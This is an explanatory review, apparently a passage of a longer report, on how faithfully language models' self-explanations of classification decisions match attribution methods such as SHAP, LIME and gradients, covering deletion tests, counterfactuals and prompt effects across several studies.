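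The result for Claude is tentative because the test measures how far the F1 score of the model's answers falls as important words are removed. If the researchers calculated F1 against the correct answers, removing the words that led to a wrong answer could correct it and raise F1, so the test would penalise a faithful explanation of a mistake.

### Does the model know what would change its label?

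Randl and colleagues also asked each model to rewrite the text with as few word changes as possible so that it would get a different label. Researchers can easily check this type of self-explanation, called a counterfactual, by giving the model the new text and seeing whether the label changes.

On food recalls, only 11% of Gemma 2B's rewrites, 41% of Gemma 7B's and 29% of Llama 3's changed the label. The models could find the important word but often failed to replace it with something that would change the label. For example, Llama 3 replaced "salmonella" with "e. coli", another biological hazard, and the Gemma models bolded "salmonella" with asterisks. So a model can identify a keyword without being able to predict how changing that word would affect its own response.

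The prompt may have been part of the problem, because it didn't say which label to aim for. On film reviews, where only one other label was possible, the rewrites changed the label 95% of the time for Gemma 7B and 94% for Llama 3, but only 39% for Gemma 2B. Even a successful rewrite may reveal little about the original decision, since replacing most of a review will usually reverse its sentiment without showing which of the original words mattered. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that models' rewrites usually changed the label but altered much more of the text than necessary.

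Self-explanations can also match human rationales more closely while being less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models wrote counterfactuals that changed their own decisions more often, and their edits were closer to human rationales. But when the prompt used rationales to guide the edits, the counterfactuals moved closer to the human rationales and changed the model's decision less often.

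### Sarkar's objection

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes a stronger claim than Randl and colleagues, arguing that a self-explanation does not explain the model's mechanism even when it names the right words. He calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

Sarkar argues that when a model is asked to explain a label it has given, it runs again and predicts more tokens. A real explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, parameters or activations that produced the label. If the model can't access these when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them. He thinks the same applies when one prompt asks for both the label and the explanation, because the explanation is still predicted text, even though the request may affect the label.

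The weak point is the assumption about access, which Sarkar states as a condition but doesn't demonstrate. When a transformer writes a token, its attention draws on internal representations of the earlier tokens. If the request for an explanation follows the label in the same conversation, these include representations the model computed while choosing the label, so some information about that decision is available. But the results for Gemma and Llama 3 give little sign that the models used it to choose which words to name.

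Sarkar's standard is also hard to apply consistently. He counts LIME and SHAP as true explanations of a mechanism, but LIME and Kernel SHAP don't examine training data, parameters or activations. Their scores are informative because they would change if the model started to rely on different words. Self-explanations might change too, and training a model to rely on a planted cue would test whether they do.

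These objections show only that a self-explanation can be accurate. Users still can't tell from the explanation itself whether it is accurate, and Sarkar's practical advice doesn't depend on his claim that accuracy is impossible. He proposes that a chatbot asked to explain itself first say that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. Users could judge those arguments on their merits without treating them as a record of how the model reached the answer.

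### Newer and larger models

*Mind the Gap*, a follow-up study by Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), tested models from 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks and reached much the same conclusion. Self-explanations largely correlated with human judgement but did not fully follow the model's decision process. The researchers described the phrases that models gave as a "guess" based on training data. Counterfactuals worked better when the researchers sampled several, with settings that made the answers more varied, and kept those that changed the label. This method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

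In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) compared self-explanations with SHAP on financial tables instead of text. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of professional licences. For each numerical feature, such as a measure of a company's debt, they asked the model whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative. They correlated the feature's values with its SHAP scores across 250 cases, counting correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral.

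On average, the models' answers matched SHAP for 25% to 57% of features, depending on the model and prompt. Random guessing among the three options would match 33%. The researchers suggest that the models relied on associations with feature names. A word like "profit" sounds positive, whatever effect the number had on the model's predictions. This resembles the common-cause reading, except that here the general association often differed from the model's behaviour.

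The study is a limited test of self-knowledge because the researchers asked about a feature's impact on "the classification task" in general, without showing the model a decision it had made. A model could correctly describe how debt affects bankruptcy and still mismatch its own SHAP scores if it predicted bankruptcies badly. The models did predict badly, with an average ROC-AUC (the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one) between 0.53 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma predicted best and agreed most with SHAP, matching it on 27 of 47 features with the better prompt. But Llama predicted worst and had the second-highest agreement, so better predictions did not consistently bring better agreement.

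No published study appears to have correlated a frontier model's own word scores with scores from SHAP, integrated gradients or another attribution method for the same decisions. Teofili and colleagues came closest, obtaining word scores both from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 themselves and from two attribution methods applied to those models, Lemon and CERTA. Lemon is a version of LIME for matching records. CERTA copies values from other records until the answer changes, and scores each value by how often changing it was necessary.

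In a deletion test, where lower scores are better, GPT-5's and Claude's self-explanations averaged 0.13 to 0.19 for individual words, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for Lemon and 0.03 for CERTA. CERTA had an advantage because it searches directly for changes that reverse the answer. The gap still suggests that GPT-5 and Claude often missed words that affected their answers, but the test doesn't measure how similar the rankings were.

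The models' field scores were also inconsistent with their word scores. The researchers asked the models to score whole fields, such as a product's name, and separately to score the words in them. When the researchers ranked the fields by their average word score, the ranking often had almost no correlation with the one from the field scores. Averaging may account for some of this, since a long field with one decisive word would get a low average. CERTA's two sets of scores agreed better, but only modestly.

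## When the rankings differ, which one better predicts the model's behaviour?

Researchers testing this by masking words have reached opposite answers. Fayyaz and colleagues found that masking the words picked out by gradients changed a model's label more often than masking the words the model named itself. Brandl and Eberle found that self-explanations were better at identifying the first few words that mattered. The conflict comes partly from the choice of models and tasks and partly from the order of masking. Brandl and Eberle queried the model to find the most effective order for masking the words in its self-explanations, but did not do the same for the gradient rankings.

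### Masking words in fine-tuned models

Fayyaz and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on e-SNLI, FEVER and the short biographies, where the model had to choose one of five medical occupations. They gave each model its own predicted label and asked for the k most important words, where k was the number of words people had marked in that text. They also took the top k words from the attention weights, the plain gradient and gradient × input. Then they masked all k words in each set at once and checked whether the label changed.

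They also fine-tuned each model on 5,000 labelled examples per task, none of which included word lists. The table shows how many e-SNLI labels changed after fine-tuning, out of 300 sentence pairs.

| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| Highest attention | 44% | 31% | 30% |
| Highest plain gradient | 50% | 47% | 45% |
| Highest gradient × input | 41% | 46% | 46% |
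| Marked by people | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Random | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| All | 69% | 57% | 81% |

For Mistral and Llama 3, the words the model named predicted its behaviour worse than random words did. One of the paper's examples suggests how this can happen. In the first sentence, five children playing soccer chase after a ball, and in the second, ten children are playing. People marked "five" and "ten" as the contradiction, but Llama 3 named "children" and "playing". The numbers still conflict without those two words, so removing them gives the model no reason to change its label. Llama 3's answer is understandable, because the prompt asked for the words most relevant to understanding the relationship between the sentences, and "children" and "playing" show that both describe the same scene.

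The models also sometimes returned the wrong number of words, or words that were not in the text. As a result, the researchers could have masked fewer than k words, but never more. The attribution methods and the random selection always supplied k words, which gave them a small advantage.

Gradient × input beat the self-explanation in all nine combinations of model and task, but the gaps were much smaller on the other two tasks. On FEVER they were 3 to 4 percentage points, and for Llama 3 on the biographies the difference was 3 texts out of 112. The strong evidence for gradients in this study therefore comes from e-SNLI.

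### When masking everything changes nothing

Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the models because the test often failed without it. Before fine-tuning, accuracy on e-SNLI was between 31% and 38%, about the same as guessing among the three labels. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both answered "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) for more than 80% of the pairs. Masking Llama 2's entire input changed none of its labels, so no explanation could do well on the test. Masking the words that an explanation picked out changed no more than about 2% of them.

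This label collapse could mislead anyone who takes a low flip rate as a sign of a bad explanation. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect it explains why earlier studies found that faithfulness depended so heavily on the model and the task. They argue that researchers designed these tests for models like BERT, which they normally trained on the task first. A chat model given only instructions may barely be doing the task.

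Their FEVER results before fine-tuning are also odd. For Llama 3, masking the words in its own explanation, the words people marked, or the whole text each changed exactly 1.33% of labels, while masking random words changed 12.67%. The first three results are also identical within Mistral and within Llama 2. Perhaps the model's and annotators' words came only from the evidence, as the prompt specified, while the other methods could also select words from the claim. Whatever the reason, these figures can't show which explanation is more faithful.

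Fine-tuning can also lower flip rates. Masking the words people had marked in the biographies changed 50% of Llama 2's labels before fine-tuning, but only 20% afterwards. The researchers think the model had learned to use more of the text, so the unmasked words were enough to identify the occupation. A flip rate therefore depends on how much other evidence the model can use, as well as on the quality of the explanation. Comparing explanations within one model is safer than comparing flip rates between models.

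### Masking one word after another

Brandl and Eberle did not fine-tune their models. The later version of their 2024 paper covers Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. For the masking test they used film reviews averaging 21 tokens and news articles averaging 945. In each article the model had to look for one sign of forced labour, such as excessive overtime or physical and sexual violence. If the model answered correctly, Brandl and Eberle asked it to list the words or passages that supported its answer.

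They then masked tokens step by step and tracked D, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the alternative. An early, steep fall in D means the explanation ranked influential tokens first. They compared the self-explanations with human rationales, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

The self-explanations produced the steepest fall, especially over the first 5% to 10% of tokens, and were overall at least as faithful as the human rationales. LRP consistently did better than gradient × input but was worse than the self-explanations at finding the first few decisive tokens. The researchers plotted these results as curves and did not report the average size of the advantage.

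Masking the self-explanation's words in greedy order, with the most damaging words first, caused the steepest fall. The researchers built this order one token at a time for reviews and three at a time for articles. When they masked the same words in random order, the effect was weaker and the sharp early fall disappeared.

The order of the words alone can produce such a result. Suppose D is 0.8 for an article, "servitude" contributes 0.6, and no other word has any effect. The model names six words, including "servitude". If they are taken in greedy order, D falls to 0.2 at the first step. If they are taken in random order, "servitude" comes up at step 3.5 on average. A gradient method that ranks "servitude" second would therefore look worse than the self-explanation in greedy order but better than it in random order.

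Researchers could remove this advantage by taking as many top-scoring gradient tokens as the model named and ordering them greedily too. Without that comparison, the claim that self-explanations are better than gradients at finding the first few tokens is weakly supported. The comparison with human rationales is fairer because Brandl and Eberle also ordered those greedily.

### Why gradient scores fall on formatting

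Brandl and Eberle also examined which tokens each explanation ranked highest. For articles about the abuse of vulnerable workers, formatting tokens made up 17% of LRP's top 5% of tokens for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, 32% for Mistral and 6% for Gemma 3. They made up only 1% to 3% of the tokens from the models' own explanations. LRP also gave high scores to news agencies, a photographer's name and pieces of web addresses, while the models tended to quote facts, figures and places from the article.

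The most extreme case is the special marker that opens the text in every prompt, which often received the highest score. Like punctuation, such markers help the model process the text, so attribution scores correctly reflect that the output depends on them. Attribution methods also score the whole prompt, including the instructions, whereas a model asked to quote evidence will quote only the article.

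A high score for the opening marker may therefore be accurate, but it can't explain why the model answered yes for one article and no for another, because both prompts contain the marker. Someone who wants to understand a particular decision could leave the markers and instructions out of the ranking without losing much. This would also make the deletion test fairer, because markers at the top of a ranking displace words from the article, and the top is where Brandl and Eberle's self-explanations had their biggest advantage.

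High scores for names, such as a news agency's, are harder to dismiss. A model might have learned that certain agencies often report on forced labour, so the name could really influence its answer, although no person would mark it as evidence. The name might also score highly without influencing the answer. Masking only the name and checking whether D changes would help to show which is the case.

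### Reconciling the two results

Fine-tuning explains some of the difference between the studies. It made the models better classifiers but seems to have made some of their self-explanations worse. On e-SNLI, the words Llama 3 named matched human rationales with an F1 of 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after it. Random words would score 0.27. The F1 of gradient × input rose from 0.45 to 0.49. During fine-tuning, the F1 of Llama 3's self-explanations and its accuracy had a correlation of −0.90. The training rewarded the model for writing a single label, which may have made it worse at listing words.

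But Llama 3's self-explanations were already poor on e-SNLI before fine-tuning. At that stage, it was the only one of the three models whose labels responded to masking, and masking the whole input changed 79% of them. Masking the words Llama 3 itself picked changed 15% of labels, compared with 18% for random words and 23% for words picked by gradient × input.

The biographies are closer to Brandl and Eberle's conditions, because the models chose the right occupation for 83% to 90% of them without fine-tuning. The table gives Fayyaz and colleagues' results for those models.

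| Words masked in biographies | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 19% | 21% | 37% |
| Highest attention | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| Highest plain gradient | 30% | 37% | 27% |
| Highest gradient × input | 28% | 37% | 29% |
| Marked by people | 44% | 50% | 41% |
| Random | 6% | 16% | 5% |

Here the words Llama 3 picked as important changed more labels than those picked by any attribution method. Fayyaz and colleagues do not discuss this result, because they drew their conclusions from the fine-tuned models. It matches Brandl and Eberle's finding for Llama 3.1. The words Mistral and Llama 2 picked still changed fewer labels than those picked by gradient scores, so a model can perform well on the task and still give self-explanations that are no better than gradient scores.

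The kind of task may matter as much as fine-tuning. In a biography or a film review, the evidence is usually in a few words, such as "surgical". In e-SNLI, the label depends on how two sentences relate, and a model that names the words they share will miss the words that conflict. Brandl and Eberle ran their masking test only on single texts. They left out their task that compares claims with evidence because there was no clear way to apply gradient methods to a set of separate statements.

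Another difference is that Fayyaz and colleagues kept every answer, while Brandl and Eberle kept only correct ones, which may favour a model that names the words people would pick. Most of Fayyaz and colleagues' answers were probably correct too after fine-tuning, so this difference may explain little of the e-SNLI gap. It matters more for the news articles, where Gemma 3 had a macro F1 of only 0.25 at detecting the abuse of vulnerable workers. A model that answered yes to every article would score between 0.11 and 0.21, because each of the signs tested appears in 12% to 26% of articles. Gemma 3 must therefore have answered yes far too often, and a test limited to articles where yes was correct would not reveal this bias.

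However, Brandl and Eberle's measure is less vulnerable to label collapse. D can fall from 0.9 to 0.3 without the label changing, so it can detect effects of masking that a flip rate would miss, even when a model heavily favours one answer.

Finally, the studies tested different parts of an explanation. Masking the first 5% to 10% of a 21-token review means masking one or two tokens, and greedy ordering ensures that these are the best ones on the list. Fayyaz and colleagues masked the whole list at once and counted only changed labels. Suppose a model names one influential word and four irrelevant ones. D would fall steeply at the first step, but masking all five words might not change the label. The same self-explanation would then score well in one study and poorly in the other.

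### Asking again without the named words

Madsen and colleagues tested self-explanations without comparing them to attribution methods. In their redaction test, the model's list of important words passes if the model can no longer label the text once those words are hidden. They asked for the second label in a new session because a chat model with its earlier explanation in context might change its answer just to match it. The four tasks were film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions about short stories, and RTE, in which the model judges whether one text follows from another. They kept only the cases the model had originally classified correctly.

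One study tested three types of explanation, in which the model listed the words it needed to make its decision, redacted those words from the text, or rewrote the text to get a different answer. No model was reliable across all the tasks and types of explanation. On film reviews, rewriting worked best for Llama 2, listing words worked best for Mistral 7B, and redacting worked best for Falcon 40B.

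The results also depended on the task. Llama 2 70B's word lists passed reliably only on RTE and on bAbI-1, a set of very simple stories with questions about where someone is. The answer usually depends on two words, a person and a place. The model's rewrites worked only on film reviews. Mistral 7B, a tenth of the size, was much better than every other model at listing the important words in reviews. But size did help within the Llama 2 family, where the 7B version's lists did very poorly.

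One of the paper's examples shows how strict the test is. Llama 2 70B labelled a review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly negative and named "awful" and "worst" as the words it needed. It still answered "negative" when both words were hidden. The rest of the review complains that an Australian story seems to be set in America and that its hero has an Irish accent, which is probably enough to show that the reviewer disliked the film. Llama 2's claim that the sentiment could not be determined without "awful" and "worst" was therefore false, even though those words may well have been the strongest evidence.

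When the researchers asked Llama 2 itself to redact the same review, it hid "Kelly", "America" and "Irish" but left "awful" and "worst". The model's two accounts of its decision both failed the test, and they were incompatible, so at most one could be a good description of the words it relied on.

The prompt also set no limit on how many words a model could name. A longer list is more likely to remove all the evidence and so pass the test, and a model that redacted everything would always pass. Madsen and colleagues did not see models redact everything, but list length could still explain some of the differences between models. Fayyaz and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the number of words.

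A failure in this test shows only that one particular explanation was unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues point out that another prompt or sample might have produced a faithful one. They still conclude that people should not generally trust self-explanations, because users cannot know which combination of model, task and explanation type they are dealing with.

### Objections to deletion tests

All of these tests share a weakness, which is that removing or masking words produces out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike almost anything in the model's training data. When the label changes, the cause may be the loss of evidence the model was using, or it may be the strangeness of the text.

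Comparing each explanation with random words only partly controls for the strangeness of masked text. On e-SNLI, masking the words with the highest gradients changed 23 percentage points more of fine-tuned Mistral's labels than masking random words. That gap would reflect the choice of words if both kinds of masking made the text equally strange, but the effect on the text depends on which words are removed. Removing a full stop can run two sentences together, removing "not" can leave a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, and removing a whole phrase may leave the rest readable. Gradient methods rank punctuation and markers highly more often than people or models do, so the strangeness of the text could affect their results more.

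Which ranking better predicts the model's behaviour can also depend on the test used. Fayyaz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yin and colleagues, which found that the words that counted as a faithful explanation varied considerably depending on whether the test removed words or added noise to the model's internal representations. Fayyaz and colleagues say that whether such tests measure faithfulness is a widely discussed and unsolved question.

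The same problem may explain one of Brandl and Eberle's results on long articles. As they masked more tokens, D fell and then rose again, so at that later stage removing evidence made the model more confident in its original answer. They suggest that news articles contain conflicting evidence, and that removing an influential phrase can change the meaning of the remaining text. Confidence could also rise because heavily masked text pushes the model back towards a default answer. Randl and colleagues saw such a default with Gemma 7B, which assigned most fully masked food recalls to a single category.

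Madsen and colleagues tried to make the edited text less strange to the model by replacing words with a visible marker instead of deleting them, and by telling the model that the text might contain redactions. This instruction had little effect on Llama 2 70B's accuracy with ordinary texts. They also argue that masking did no harm, because results were similar whether the model redacted the text itself or only listed the important words. They reason that a model must be familiar with text it has written, including the markers.

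That argument is not fully convincing. With both kinds of explanation, the model ends up reading a text full of redaction markers, so if the markers distort its answers, they could distort both results in the same way. Similar pass rates also don't mean the two explanations list the same words, as the Ned Kelly review shows.

Another remedy is to retrain the model on masked texts so that gaps are no longer unusual input, as Madsen and other colleagues did in earlier work on attribution methods. However, the retrained model may learn to rely on words that the original ignored. A good result would then show that the chosen words carry information about the label, but not that the original model used them.

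### Predicting answers to new questions

Researchers can avoid damaged text by testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026) ran such a test on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Each model answered 1,204 pairs of ordinary questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, then saw the first question and its answer and predicted the original model's answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

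The attribution explanations came from a version of SHAP adapted to generated answers. Hong and Roth turned its scores into plain statements, for example that the model relied mainly on a particular sentence. They compared these statements with the model's own short justification, written after the answer, and its step-by-step reasoning, written before it. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of answers that the judge predicted exactly.

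| Explanation shown to the judge | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top-scoring sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top features, reworded by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

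The sentence that attribution ranked highest helped a judge predict Llama 3's answers more than a justification the model wrote after answering, but less than reasoning it wrote before answering. These results are little evidence about word rankings, because the single most important word barely helped the judge. For a question about who patented a type of steam engine in 1805, that word was "Arthur", which gives no hint of how Llama 3 would answer other questions.

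The large gains may simply come from facts about the passage that the explanations supplied. The judge, GPT-5 mini, saw the questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage. An explanation that quoted the passage could help the judge even if it revealed nothing about the model. In one example, a model noted in its reasoning that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question asked when that office was founded. The judge guessed a date when it had not seen the reasoning, but correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer when it had.

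Hong and Roth found that showing the judge a random sentence from Llama 3's passage added only 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-scoring sentence, so the choice of sentence clearly mattered. But many of the questions the passages can't answer closely resemble ones they can, so a sentence that answers one may often be relevant to the other. That alone could make the top-scoring sentence more useful than a random one.

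In the other check, the judge used one model's reasoning to predict a different model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning added an average of 18.2 points when the judge predicted the other two models' answers, compared with 24.0 when it predicted Llama 3's own. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, and a smaller part may have been specific to Llama 3.

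Supplying facts can't fully explain the results, because the reworded explanations also described the evidence, in about 30 words each, and hardly helped. The results also depended on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini, the top-scoring sentence added only 3.9 points for Llama 3, while the model's reasoning still added 17.9. A clearer test would give the judge the full passage in every condition, so that an explanation could improve the judge's predictions only by showing how the model uses the passage.

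## How much do the wording and format of the request change the result?

Changing the request can change both the words a model names and the label it gives. ChatGPT's accuracy varied by 12 percentage points across five prompts that Huang and colleagues tried. When Fayyaz and colleagues told models how many words to pick, the models' choices overlapped more with human rationales in all 15 combinations of model and task. But no format produced clearly more faithful explanations.

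### Order and length

Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same 100 film reviews under each prompt.

| What ChatGPT had to write | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 92% |
| Label, then a score for every word | 88% |
| A score for every word, then the label | 85% |
| Label, then a top-k list | 83% |
| A top-k list, then the label | 80% |

Asking for the words before the label lowered accuracy by three points in both formats, but that is only three reviews and could easily be chance. The gap between the best and worst prompts is less likely to be chance. At least 12 reviews must have received different labels under those two prompts, and chance would produce such a gap less than 5% of the time.

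Huang and colleagues suggest that word scores can't capture the reasoning behind a sentiment label, so a label based on them is less accurate. This doesn't explain why accuracy also fell when ChatGPT gave the label first, before writing any scores. In that case, only the prompt could have made the difference. The prompts also differed in other ways, such as the label-only prompt leaving out the instruction that ChatGPT should do its best even if the sentence made no sense.

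The researchers then ran deletion tests on the top-k lists, using the k highest-scoring words for the other explanations. Better explanations have higher comprehensiveness, more label flips and lower sufficiency.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Words before label** | | | |
| Occlusion | 0.16 | 0.34 | 29% |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.28 | 40% |
| ChatGPT's full scores | 0.11 | 0.32 | 32% |
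| ChatGPT's top-k list | 0.10 | 0.27 | 34% |
| **Label before words** | | | |
| Occlusion | 0.11 | 0.29 | 17% |
| LIME | 0.18 | 0.26 | 31% |
| ChatGPT's full scores | 0.11 | 0.30 | 29% |
| ChatGPT's top-k list | 0.11 | 0.25 | 31% |

The lists had better sufficiency than the full scores by 0.05 in both orders, and the two were nearly equal on the other tests, so there is little reason to prefer either format. LIME did slightly better than both. It was first or tied for first on comprehensiveness and label flips, and its sufficiency was within 0.01 of the best. Huang and colleagues found no clear winner, a reasonable conclusion from 100 reviews.

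The wording of the list prompts may have hurt ChatGPT's results on negative reviews. ChatGPT had to rank the most significant words from the most to the least positive sentiment, so it could reasonably have listed words that counted against a negative label. Selecting the words with the highest full scores has the same problem. In the review of the film whose star is in a coma, ChatGPT gave its two highest scores to "good" and "sign", followed by a three-way tie between "It" and two instances of "'s". A list of the four highest-scoring words would leave out "coma", which scored −0.7.

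It is also unclear which classifier these tests apply to. Huang and colleagues say they treated each list as an explanation of the classifier that gives full scores, because they couldn't get a list without changing the prompt. But they report the results next to the accuracies of the list prompts, 80% and 83%. If they did test the full-score classifier, the lists came from one prompt and the decisions from another.

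### Copied scores

To get less rounded numbers, Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT worked examples with word scores they had chosen by intuition. In one example, "great" scored 0.825 and "the" scored 0.033. ChatGPT then scored a new review, about a film that offers "great insight into the neurotic mindset of all comics". It gave "great" 0.825 and all four instances of "the" 0.033.

ChatGPT also gave a score of 0.033 to 11 other words, including "absolute" and "top", although the review uses them to describe comics at "the absolute top of the game". It gave "film" 0.607, almost the same as the 0.608 for "movie" in the example. But it did not copy every score, since it gave "have" 0.033 when one of the examples had given it 0.155.

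The researchers chose the score for "the" before giving ChatGPT the new review, so the score can't reflect how the word affected that review's label. The repeated score for "great" is weaker evidence of copying, because the word might affect the labels of similar reviews in similar ways.

Copying scores from the examples can also change the ranking. Huang and colleagues mention another case in which "the" had a score of 0.163 in the examples and ChatGPT tended to reuse that score. In the review about comics, it would have put "the" above "some" and "into", which both got 0.091.

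A more direct test would change only the example's score for "the", say from 0.033 to 0.3, and recalculate the occlusion scores under the new prompt. If ChatGPT's score for the word rose to 0.3 while the occlusion score stayed the same, ChatGPT's score would reflect the example rather than the word's effect.

This shows that ChatGPT can produce plausible scores without measuring anything about its decision, though it doesn't prove that its scores are equally uninformative when the prompt has no examples. Huang and colleagues called this imitation fundamentally flawed, because an explanation should reflect the model's own reasoning. They used prompts without examples for their main experiments. Madsen and colleagues also avoided examples, because good ones would need true explanations of the model's decisions, which people can't provide.

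### Telling the model how many words to pick

Fayyaz and colleagues asked models for the most important words using two prompts. One let the model choose how many to list, and the other required exactly as many as people had marked in that text. The table shows the F1 overlap with human rationales, first with a free choice and then with a fixed number.

| Model | e-SNLI | FEVER | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
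| Mistral 7B | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.26 | 0.38 → 0.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.46 | 0.15 → 0.21 | 0.33 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 → 0.43 | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.47 → 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.23 → 0.34 | 0.43 → 0.54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.53 → 0.61 |
| Random words, fixed number | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

On FEVER, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 is 0.43 when the prompt fixes the number of words to pick, well above the 0.34 for random words. When the model chooses how many words to pick, its F1 falls to 0.29, below the random score. The random baseline uses the fixed number, so it is only a rough guide to chance for lists of other lengths.

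The models may not have chosen better words when they knew the number. If a model lists m words, people marked h, and the two lists share t, then

F1 = 2t / (m + h)

Suppose people marked 12 words and the model lists 4, of which 2 match. F1 is 4/16, or 0.25. If the model lists 12 words and half still match, F1 rises to 12/24, or 0.50. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that models and annotators have different thresholds for calling a word important. They don't report how long the freely chosen lists were, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from length alone.

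The fixed number also gives the model a hint from the annotators that an ordinary user wouldn't have. It suits a deletion test, where every method should mask the same number of words, but it may overstate how closely the model's unaided answers match human judgement. The researchers ran their deletion tests only with the fixed number, so they could not show whether it made the explanations more faithful.

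These overlap scores also provide little evidence of how models explain their own decisions. When comparing the models' words with human rationales, Fayyaz and colleagues put the correct label in the prompt, even if the model had predicted a different one. Before fine-tuning, Mistral was right on only 31% of the e-SNLI pairs, so it was usually picking words to support a label it had not predicted.

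The wording also varied with the task. For e-SNLI, the prompt asked for words relevant to "understanding the relationship" between the sentences. For the biographies, it asked for words that indicate why the person is described as, for example, a surgeon. This is closer to a question about the label, and all five models had their highest F1 on the biographies when the number of words was fixed, but the biographies may also be easier. Researchers could check by changing the e-SNLI prompt to ask why the pair is a contradiction.

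### Rewording and translation

Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B with six versions of their prompts. They asked about the sentiment in neutral terms, or asked what "you" or "a human" would call it, and they marked missing words as either redacted or removed. These changes made little difference to how often an explanation passed their test, which checks whether the model can still label the text without the words it named.

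The researchers thought asking about "you" might matter if the model had some knowledge of itself. For the review of the Ned Kelly film, Llama 2 named "awful" and "worst" under all six prompts, including those that asked which words a human would need. It may have relied on the same words a person would, or it may have treated every prompt as a question about human readers.

Prompts with similar pass rates can also produce different explanations. When Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 to redact the Ned Kelly review, it removed three words under the neutral prompt and seven under the prompts that mentioned "you" or "a human". It left "awful" and "worst" visible each time, so all three explanations failed. The researchers compared pass rates but didn't report how many words the explanations shared.

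Explanations that pass can differ too. Llama 2 gave two that passed when it had to judge whether a news item showed that Microsoft had raised Hotmail's storage to 250MB. When asked for a list, it gave eight items, including "Microsoft" and "storage capacity". It left both of those visible when asked to redact the text, and hid "Hotmail", "250MB" and the names of three rivals instead.

Formatting can affect which words the test removes. The list for the Hotmail text included "rival(s)", but "rivals" stayed in the edited text, presumably because the software found no exact match. In a related problem, some models tested by Fayyaz and colleagues separated words with commas instead of the requested vertical bars, so the researchers adjusted their software to read those answers.

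Madsen and colleagues' result is reassuring but limited, because they tried the variations on only one model and took a single answer to each prompt with a fixed random seed. They did not measure how much the words would vary across repeats of the same request. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were much less consistent when Teofili and colleagues changed the unit from whole fields to single words.

Brandl and Eberle used film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, with the prompts translated to match. In most cases, the words the models chose agreed moderately with those people marked, with a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6. The exceptions were Mistral 7B, at 0.32 in Danish and 0.31 in Italian, and Gemma 3 12B, at 0.33 in Danish. Both still classified the reviews well in those languages, with macro F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.97. A model can therefore still label reviews correctly when its choice of words agrees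 less with the annotators'.

The English prompt listed the negative answer first, while the Danish and Italian prompts listed the positive one first. The English and Danish follow-ups asked for words that show evidence for the label, but the Italian one asked for words that motivate the choice of label. Different annotators also marked the words in each language. Any of these differences, or the language itself, could have contributed to the lower kappa values.

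The same caution applies to comparisons between tasks. Brandl and Eberle requested individual words from film reviews, up to a maximum number, but parts of the text from news articles, with no maximum. They attribute the lower agreement on the articles to longer texts and a harder task, but the different request may also have contributed.

### When the prompt changes the decision

A new prompt can change the decision as well as the explanation. For the review that praises Ford's portrait of a soldier, the Pearson correlation between ChatGPT's scores under Huang and colleagues' two full-score prompts is 0.46. ChatGPT gave "soldier" a score of 0 when the scores came first and 0.7 when the label came first. Much of the disagreement comes from "conflicted", which received opposite signs under the two prompts. The correlation rises to 0.77 if signs are ignored.

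The two sets of scores could both be accurate even though they differ, because the prompt may change which words ChatGPT relies on. Suppose its label depended mainly on "wonderful" under one prompt and on "deserves" under the other. If ChatGPT named "wonderful" both times, its explanations would be consistent, but the one for the second prompt would be wrong.

Removing a word left ChatGPT's confidence unchanged (an occlusion score of 0) far more often when the prompt put the scores first. The confidence can also change while the explanation stays the same. For the review about "the rhythms of its subject", both list prompts produced "rhythms", "experience" and "watch", but ChatGPT's confidence was 0.9 when the list came first and 0.8 when the label came first.

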